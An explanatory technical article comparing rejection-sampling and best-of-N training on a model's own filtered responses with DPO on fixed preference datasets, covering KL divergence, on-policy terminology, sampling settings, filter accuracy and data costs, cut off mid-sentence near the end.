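# Training a language model on its own filtered responses compared with fixed preference data from other sources

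## The two kinds of training data and the terms needed to compare them

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and give honest answers, a phase called post-training or alignment tuning. They get the example responses for this phase in two main ways. They can sample responses from the model they are training, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. Or they can use a fixed collection of responses that other models or people wrote, usually in pairs with the better one labelled. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, treats the source of the responses as the first design choice, since training can act only on behaviour that appears in some response.

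Suppose a user writes: "I have proved that 0.999... is smaller than 1. Can you check my proof?" The developer wants the model to point out the error, but it often praises the proof instead. To create training data, the developer samples sixteen of the model's own responses to this prompt. A second model, acting as a judge, checks whether each response identifies the mistake. If five do, the developer trains the model on those five and discards the other eleven. The judge is the filter, the model being trained is the student, and the pass rate is 5/16, or 31%.

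To use stored data, the developer looks up the prompt in a preference dataset, which gives two responses to it, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The student wrote neither. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's online course on post-training gives a real example, in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. The open model Olmo 3, released in November 2025, was trained on data built on this idea. UltraFeedback, an older public dataset that many experiments use, has about 60,000 prompts with responses from a pool of different models (Li and Khashabi, 2025, *SIMPLEMIX*).

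### How probable a response is

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it takes the prompt and the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Sampling draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, with the symbol $\pi$. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

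$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero for an event that is certain to happen and more negative for less likely events. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

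The probability of sampling one exact response is usually tiny. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.3 nats per token, or a typical token probability of about 0.74. Its total log-probability is −60, so its probability is $e^{-60}$, or about $9\times10^{-27}$. A machine that had sampled a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have produced that exact text about four times on average. If the average log-probability is instead −1.2 nats per token, a typical token probability of about 0.30, the response has probability $e^{-240}$, or about $6\times10^{-105}$, and no feasible amount of sampling is likely to produce it.

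Any long response has a tiny sequence probability, even one the model has just written, so a tiny probability does not by itself show that a response is unlike what the model would write. Comparing the probabilities of different responses is informative, preferably per token, because length alone lowers the total. Small sequence probabilities are also consistent with a pass rate of 31%, because an enormous number of different texts would point out the user's error, and the pass rate is the sum of their probabilities.

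### Two losses and two divergences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train on a response. It raises the probability of every token in a given target. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and target responses, and a student $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

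where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each token adds its own share to the loss. A token to which the student already gives probability 0.74 adds 0.3, and a token at 0.30 adds 1.2. In the example, each of the five responses that passed the judge serves as a target. The formula has no term for the eleven failures.

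SFT pulls the student's distribution towards the distribution of the data, and the usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It comes in two directions. With $q$ as the target distribution and $\pi_\theta$ as the student:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right]\qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

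Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalises a student that gives little probability to outputs the target often produces. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so it penalises a student that often produces outputs the target rarely does.

Suppose, for example, that there are only three possible responses. A and B are equally good, C is bad, and the target almost never produces C. One student concentrates its probability on A, and another spreads it evenly.

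| Distribution | A | B | C | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student settled on A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student spread evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The even student is much closer to the target under forward KL, although a third of its responses are bad. Under reverse KL, the student concentrated on A is closer, although it almost never gives one of the good answers. This is why forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL from the data to the student, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the student.

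Reverse KL has a second use, as a leash. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the student to score well under a reward $r(x,y)$, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student as it was before this phase:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

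The constant $\beta$ sets how tight the leash is. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from this objective and removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. The derivation takes three steps. The best possible policy under the objective has a closed form, namely the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

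$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over all possible responses. Next, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Finally, assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs:

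$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad\text{where } \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "losing"). The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ compares the student's probability for a response with the reference model's, and is positive when training has made the response more likely.

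Before training, the student and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −240 and the rejected one −250, and training changes the student's log-probabilities to −230 and −270. The log-ratios are then +10 and −20, a difference of 30. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, $\sigma(0.1 \times 30)=\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. With $\beta=0.01$, the student would need a difference of 300 to reach the same loss, so a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further from the reference.

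But the loss is also 0.05 if the student moves to −250 and −290, where the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start and the rejected one has dropped further. Researchers call this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It can happen because DPO controls only the difference between the two log-probabilities, while the SFT loss directly controls the log-probability of the chosen response.

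The DPO formula does not depend on who wrote the two responses. The original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues starts by sampling both from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and asking people to choose between them. But they noted that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets. When the model behind such a dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to whatever had produced the data. DPO is known as a method for training on other models' data because reusing existing datasets is convenient.

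### On-policy is a matter of degree

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current student or from the student as it was at the start of the current training round. A round is one cycle of sampling a batch of responses and training on it. Off-policy data come from any other distribution. Off-model data are off-policy data written by a different model or a person.

| Source of the responses | On-policy | Off-model |
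|---|---|---|
| The student at the current update | Yes | No |
| The student at the start of the round | Yes | No |
| An older checkpoint of the student | No | No |
| The student under a different prompt | No | No |
| Another model, or a person | No | Yes |

The term "off-model" comes from the LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, which also gives an example of off-policy data that are not off-model. The experimenters told each model in its system prompt to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and then trained the same model on them with the pirate instruction removed. The data are off-policy because the model would almost never give those answers under the ordinary prompt, but they are not off-model because the model wrote them itself.

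Even the two "Yes" rows differ, because the student changes with each update while the samples stay the same. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways samples go stale. First, the developer may draw a large batch and train on it in small portions. If the developer samples 256 responses and uses 64 per update, the last portion comes from the student as it was three updates earlier. Second, the developer may train on the same responses several times. In both cases, the KL divergence between the current student and the student that produced the samples measures how stale they are.

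Other papers use a single number to describe how often the data is refreshed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines $s$ as the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. It reports DPO runs at $s=1$, where every update uses fresh responses, at 5, 10 and 100, and at $s=\infty$, where the starting model generates all the data once before training. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses $F$, the number of times someone collects and labels new pairs. $F=1$ means a single collection before training, and $F=T$ means a collection at each of the $T$ training steps. Intermediate values matter in practice because human annotators cannot label new responses after every update.

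Authors use "on-policy" and "online" in different ways. Li and Khashabi count samples from the starting model as on-policy, and acknowledge in a footnote that the reinforcement learning literature is stricter. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, describe on-policy sampling as sampling under the model's current parameters, and class DPO on a static dataset as off-policy. Xu and colleagues call a method online if any of its data come from intermediate versions of the student, and on-policy only if all its data match the student at the time of use. *Humanline* (2025) follows the common habit of shortening "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline", which merges the online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions. According to a footnote in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026),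 many methods labelled "online" are only partially online, because they collect data in batches and may mix in responses from elsewhere.

"Offline" is the most confusing term because its meaning varies between papers. In Song's survey, it refers to fixed responses from stronger models or curated datasets. In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, the offline condition uses responses that the student itself wrote before training began, which Li and Khashabi would call on-policy. A finding that "online beats offline" may therefore come from comparing the student's newer samples with its older ones, or the student's samples with another model's. To tell which, readers need to check which model produced the responses and when.

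### Three choices that often travel together

Much of the literature compares whole methods, each of which combines several decisions. Three matter here: where the responses came from, whether training only raises the probabilities of responses or also lowers some, and how often the developer refreshes the samples.

Who wrote the responses does not by itself determine whether training raises or lowers their probability. With the sixteen responses about 0.999..., filtered SFT raises the probability of the five that passed and makes no direct use of the rest. DPO can train on the same sixteen if the developer pairs a response that passed with one that failed. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for mathematics problems, drawing one correct and one incorrect solution at random and skipping any prompt where the solutions were all right or all wrong. Their other method, group relative policy optimization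 (GRPO), scores each response by its reward minus the group's average. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average is 0.31, so each pass gets a weight of +0.69 and each failure gets −0.31, which lowers the probability of the failures without using pairs.

Tajwar and colleagues sorted the common methods along similar lines. They call an update that pushes a response's probability down a negative gradient.

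| Method | What it does | Samples from the student during training | More than one update per sample | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against a reward model, with limits on stale samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Reinforcement learning with a single update per sample | Yes | No | Yes |
| ReST, online best-of-N | SFT on the student's highest-scoring samples, then resampling | Yes | Yes | No |
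| Online RWR | SFT on the student's samples, with higher-reward samples weighted more | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO, IPO | Loss on the difference between chosen and rejected responses in a fixed dataset | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Pref-FT | SFT on the chosen responses in a fixed dataset | No | Not applicable | No |
| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N | SFT on weighted or top-scoring responses from a fixed dataset | No | Not applicable | No |

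The table's sampling column does not separate who wrote the responses from how often they are refreshed. A "No" there means only that the method draws no new responses once training has begun. The fixed dataset may hold pairs from the student's own starting point, which Tajwar and colleagues describe as the typical case, or pairs from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, as in their UltraFeedback runs. Authorship and refresh rate need to be separated because a dataset that the student wrote earlier is very different from one that a stronger model wrote.

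The choices also interact. Tajwar and colleagues proved that SFT on weighted or filtered responses from a fixed dataset minimises a forward KL divergence to the ideal policy, while the same kind of weighted training on samples repeatedly drawn from the current student minimises a form of reverse KL. Refreshing the samples can therefore make a method mode-seeking even though it never explicitly lowers any response's probability.

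On-policy distillation, a newer family of methods, does not fit in the table. The student writes the responses and a stronger model, the teacher, supplies the training signal, so who wrote a response and who judged it are separate questions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the teacher computes its own log-probability for every token the student produced, and training lowers the per-token reverse KL between student and teacher. The student therefore gets a signal for each token, whereas a judge's verdict gives one signal for the whole response. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) presents the approach as a remedy for the mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the model's own text, which it has to continue in deployment.

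The most natural comparison, filtered SFT on the student's samples against DPO on stored pairs from other models, changes both authorship and loss, and often the refresh rate as well. If one side wins, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Better-controlled experiments hold the loss fixed. Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout and varied only the source of the pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did the same with IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Their offline runs drew responses from a fixed dataset, and their online runs drew them from the current student. They also compared students at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither side could win merely by having moved further. The runs still differed in their labels, because the online runs' new responses needed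 new labels, which came from a preference model trained on the same fixed pairs.

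## Generating and filtering responses from the model being trained

To train a student on its own responses, a developer chooses prompts, samples several responses to each, scores them, keeps or pairs some of them, trains the student on those, and then samples again from the updated student. This is usually called rejection sampling. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used but least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, with no canonical implementation. Most of the settings below therefore come from reports on individual projects, and few are based on systematic comparisons.

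### Choosing prompts and sampling responses

The easiest source of prompts is the set the student saw in instruction tuning, though Lambert warns that reusing all of it can cause some overfitting. Prompts also need to be of suitable difficulty, because comparing a prompt's samples gives no signal if they all pass or all fail. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, drops prompts that the student already solves and, in most stages, prompts it never solves. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that removing both kinds made reinforcement learning more stable and more efficient for a given KL divergence.

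The sampler divides the model's raw token scores by a temperature, $T$, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Many samplers also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-p allows the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Samples follow the model's distribution exactly only at $T=1$ with no truncation, the setting Lanchantin and colleagues used.

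A higher temperature makes responses more varied, which raises the chance that one is unusually good but also produces more broken ones. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course suggests 0.7 to 1.0. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) puts the best value at 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples from a model that has already been through RLHF, though the best value changes from round to round. Meta later used lower temperatures for non-English prompts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), early rounds drew the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1, and the final round fixed it at 0.6, because responses sampled at higher temperatures sometimes switched language partway through. For reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, *T1* (2025) reports that runs at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps, that about 1.2 worked better, and that much higher values hurt. The right setting probably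 depends on how concentrated the student's distribution already is and on whether the filter catches the broken responses.

Temperature and truncation can improve a student even without a filter for correctness. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and ran SFT on the rest without checking whether the code worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark. Zhang and colleagues had changed the sampling temperature and cut off the least likely tokens, and SFT built those changes into the weights. Unfiltered samples drawn at $T=1$ without truncation would on average have left the student where it was, since they would have had the same distribution as the student. Adjusting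 the temperature of the original model without SFT only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

A gain after filtered SFT may not come from the filter. Lambert's published code includes a control for this, which trains a second copy of the student on randomly chosen samples from the same pool. If the filtered run does not beat the random one, the gain did not come from the filter.

In other settings, training helps only when the responses are filtered. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes two SFT runs that each trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 records of the model itself carrying out long multi-step tasks. The average score was 0.421 with a filter and 0.205 without, and the unfiltered run left the model worse than before training. Similarly, training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its own coding solutions did not help, and sometimes hurt, until Meta added checks that ran the code.

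### Scoring and selecting

Rules are suited to answers that a program can check. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used Math-Verify, an open tool that compares the final answer with a reference and treats 2/4 and 1/2 as equal. For ordinary chat, they used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which scores each response with a single number. A judge model can apply a written criterion, such as whether the response points out the error in the user's proof. All of these methods make mistakes, and learned scorers are usually easier to exploit than rules. Chang and colleagues therefore put most of the training stages with checkable answers early and left the preference judge to the end, so that the model being trained had less time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

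It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a system that plans and writes code, uses three filters in sequence. The first removes code that does not run, the second removes outputs with missing results, and the third uses a group of judge models to look for mismatches between the request, the plan and the code.

Meta scored Llama 3's training examples with a reward model and with Llama 3 itself as a judge, and the two often disagreed. Meta kept an example if its reward score was in the top quarter or if the judge gave it full marks. Accepting either signal, rather than requiring both, recovered the most good examples on an internal test. For code, Meta used a stricter rule that kept only responses with full marks for both correctness and style. This at first lowered benchmark scores because the rule mostly removed answers to hard prompts.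 Meta fixed this by revising some of the hardest answers until they passed.

The same bias towards easy prompts appears when a developer ranks responses across prompts. In Lambert's example, five prompts have four responses each, and the best scores for the prompts are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps all five prompts. Taking the five highest scores overall drops the last prompt and keeps two responses to the third, because its second-best response also scored 0.7. A developer can make scores comparable across prompts by replacing each score with its percentile among the reference model's own responses to the same prompt, as was done for the open Swiss model Apertus (*Apertus*, 2025).

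### What a yes/no filter aims at

Let $\pi$ be the student at the start of a round, and let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is the total probability of the passing responses:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

Discarding the failures leaves samples from a new distribution, which is the target that SFT then pulls the student towards:

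$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The filtered responses follow the student's distribution, restricted to responses that pass and divided by the pass rate so that it sums to one. This is also the ideal RLHF policy when the reward is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a failure. Unlike in the general case, the developer can estimate the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ by counting passes, because it equals the pass rate.

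Statisticians use rejection sampling when they want samples from a target distribution but can only draw from another one. They accept each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the other distribution. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) derives the version for language models. If the target is the distribution of reasoning that leads to the right answer, the acceptance probability is the chance that the sampled reasoning yields that answer. In mathematics this chance is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the rule amounts to keeping responses with correct answers.

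The distance from the student to the target follows in one line. For every passing response, $q$ is exactly $1/Z$ times $\pi$, so the log-ratio is the same constant everywhere:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=-\log Z(x)$$

If 25% of the student's responses pass the filter, each passing response is four times as likely in the filtered distribution as in the student's, so the filtered distribution has a KL divergence of $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats from the student's. Suppose another model writes 200-token responses whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 under that model and −1.2 under the student. Its distribution has a KL divergence of $200\times0.9=180$ nats from the student's.

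Filtering multiplies the probability of each response by either $1/Z$ or 0, so it cannot produce a response to which the student gave zero probability. Real models almost never give exactly zero, but a response with probability $e^{-240}$ will in practice never be sampled. Changing the prompts can make a rare behaviour more common, but that is a separate technique. Filtering also preserves the relative probabilities of the responses that pass. For example, if gentle and blunt corrections both pass, and the student was three times as likely to correct the user gently as bluntly, the target is too.

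No other target that always passes is closer to the student. Take any distribution $p$ that produces only passing responses. Since $\log\frac{p}{\pi}=\log\frac{p}{q}+\log\frac{q}{\pi}$, and the last term is always $-\log Z$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)-\log Z$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only if $p=q$. Filtering therefore makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that ensures every response passes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL divergence is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its existing capabilities. The formula describes the target distribution, though, which the trained student only approximates. SFT on a finite sample also changes the student's behaviour on other prompts, as intended, but the formula does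 not measure how large those changes are.

### Best-of-N

Meta's reports use "rejection sampling" for a slightly different rule, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, $y$ wins when all $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ and they do not all score lower. So the winner has the distribution

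$$\pi_N(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

If the student never produces $y$, then $F(y)=F^-(y)$ and the difference is zero. Best-of-N cannot add a new response either.

Its distance from the student has a simple ceiling:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi)\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=8$ this is $2.08-0.875$, or 1.20 nats, slightly less than for a filter that passes 25% of responses. For $N=30$ it is 2.43 nats. Many papers treated the formula as an equality until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when individual responses are so improbable that samples almost never repeat, and loose when there are few distinct outcomes. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. They also showed that the best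 of $N$ beats an ordinary sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 89% for $N=8$.

Best-of-N and threshold filtering behave differently on hard prompts. Best-of-N always keeps a response, even if all $N$ are bad. If a yes/no judge passes 25% of responses and $N=8$, all eight fail 10% of the time, and the developer then trains on a failure unless a threshold removes it. A threshold alone keeps nothing in such cases, so the prompt drops out of the data.

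### Training on the passes or on pairs

Once the samples have scores, the developer can run SFT on those that passed or build preference pairs, each with one passing and one failing response. The sixteen responses about 0.999... would give 55 possible pairs. Pairs make use of the failures, but it is unclear how much this helps. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which trains only on positively rewarded samples, was competitive with GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, and saw no substantial change compared with using one random pair.

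The usual rule for open-ended prompts is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this rule can work less well as the number of samples grows. They drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven by reward: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest the mean $\mu$ and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. They then trained each of four students with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

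| Student | Highest vs lowest | $\mu+2\sigma$ vs $\mu-2\sigma$ | Highest vs $\mu-2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 16.8% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 15.9% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 32.6% | 34.2% |

Replacing the worst response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ helped every student, by five points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by less than one for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Pairs with little difference in reward did badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.6% when the chosen response was at $\mu+2\sigma$ and the rejected one at $\mu+\sigma$. The highest-versus-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six sets whose loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, which suggests overfitting. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 responses is often obviously broken, so the student can tell it from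 the best one without learning much about quality.

Their practical rule is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With 400 samples per prompt, this brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the highest-scoring sample was paired with the lowest. Earlier work had already reported 48.2% for highest-lowest pairs with only five samples per prompt, so the extra sampling improved the result little on this measure. Song divides other rules into those that favour pairs with a clear margin and those that favour cases where the model is uncertain. Meta took the first approach for Llama 3 and discarded pairs that annotators had rated as nearly equal.

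### From constitutional AI to current recipes

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the general idea of rejection sampling to John von Neumann in 1951. An early use of a model's own text for alignment was the supervised stage of Anthropic's constitutional AI in 2022. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. A helpful model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it, whereas rejection sampling would have discarded the bad answer. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

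Two methods from 2023 established the standard forms of the sampling loop. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples several responses to each prompt, runs SFT on the highest-scoring one and repeats with the updated model. ReST (reinforced self-training) samples a large batch and trains on it several times, raising the score threshold each time, then samples again. This requires less generation, but more of the training data comes from an older version of the model. Llama 2 (2023) went through several rounds in which the 70-billion-parameter chat model supplied the samples. Meta used only fine-tuning on filtered samples until the fourth version, then added PPO. The smaller Llama 2 models trained on the large model's samples, so their data were off-model. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt, running SFT on the best and then applying DPO.

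Lanchantin and colleagues documented a full recipe from 2025. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat prompts are 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the mathematics prompts come from about 261,000 problems with checkable answers. Chat pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and mathematics pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. DPO then trains on the pairs. The chat run lasts 1,500 updates, and the developers keep the checkpoint with the best reward on held-out prompts after correcting for length, because the reward model favours long answers. They varied only the refresh rate:

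| Sampling model refreshed | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 updates | Not reported | 58.5% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Refreshing helped a great deal, especially in chat, but refreshing at every update was hardly better than refreshing every ten updates. Refreshing less often is convenient because the developer can generate all the responses between refreshes in parallel.

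*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that code models got worse over five rounds of training on their own output, under every filter strategy tested. Lambert considers such collapse mostly a problem of unfiltered loops with a single model, and recommends using human data, varied teachers and filters, and removing duplicates. The code experiments suggest that filters alone may not be enough to prevent it.

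Current training recipes often combine data sources. Chang and colleagues began with SFT on about nine million public examples, none of which they regenerated with their own model. In the later reinforcement learning stages, they used samples from the model being trained.

### What a kept response costs

With a yes/no filter that passes a fraction $Z$ of samples, the developer generates $1/Z$ samples on average for each one kept. At a 25% pass rate, collecting 10,000 passing responses of 400 tokens each requires the model to write about 40,000 responses, or 16 million tokens, of which 12 million are discarded. The filter has to check all 40,000 responses. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human and less than one cent from a model. At those prices, 40,000 labels would cost at least $40,000 from people and under $400 from a judge model. *CRAFT*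 kept 15,100 of more than 100,000 samples, so it generated at least 6.6 for each one kept.

Developers often limit the number of attempts. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the filter dropped a prompt if the model had produced no passing response after five tries. Such a limit does not change the average cost of a kept response, but it does change which prompts survive:

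| Pass rate | Samples per kept response | Prompts dropped after five tries | Distance of target from student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.03% | 0.22 nats |
| 50% | 2 | 3% | 0.69 nats |
| 25% | 4 | 24% | 1.39 nats |
| 5% | 20 | 77% | 3.00 nats |
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 4.61 nats |

An average pass rate can hide how few responses pass on hard prompts. Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts have a pass rate of 80% and the other half 5%, and the developer draws sixteen samples for each. About 6,800 of the 16,000 responses pass, or one for every 2.4 samples. But 94% of the kept responses answer easy prompts, and 44% of the hard prompts have no passing response. To get four passing responses for every prompt, the developer would need about five samples for each easy prompt and 80 for each hard one. The total is 42,500 samples for 4,000 kept responses, or 10.6 samples per kept response. *Optimizing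 Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* also objects to giving every prompt an equal number of samples.

Best-of-N generates $N$ samples for each response it keeps, whatever the pass rate. For Llama 3, Meta generated 10 to 30 samples per kept response, and better memory management more than doubled the speed of generation. Preference pairs need both a passing and a failing response, so prompts where every sample passes or every sample fails are unusable. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped about half of their mathematics prompts for this reason. At that rate, with eight samples per prompt, each usable pair would require sixteen samples.

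A newer design avoids discarding responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes its use in the last training stage of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model. The student writes a response, and a judge model writes advice on how to bring it closer to a charter of principles. The student then recomputes the probabilities of the response's tokens with the advice in its context, and training moves it towards those probabilities. Even a poor response can thus provide a training signal, but the judge has to critique every response.

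## What filtering fails to remove

### Errors that vary from response to response

Suppose that 5% of a student's responses are bad, and that the filter rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Of 1,000 responses, 50 are bad and 5 of those pass, while 950 are good and 855 pass. Bad responses therefore make up 5 of the 860 kept, or 0.58%. The filter lowers the ratio of bad to good responses ninefold, from 1 in 19 to 1 in 171, because a good response is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one.

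The same filter does much worse on hard prompts. If 95% of the responses to a prompt are bad, the odds are 19 to 1. Dividing by nine leaves about two bad responses for each good one, so 68% of the responses that pass are bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which deals with repeated rounds of training on mathematics, gives the general formula. If the student solves a problem with probability $\alpha$, the filter passes a wrong solution with probability $\epsilon$, and the overall pass rate is $\rho$, then the share of wrong solutions among those that pass is

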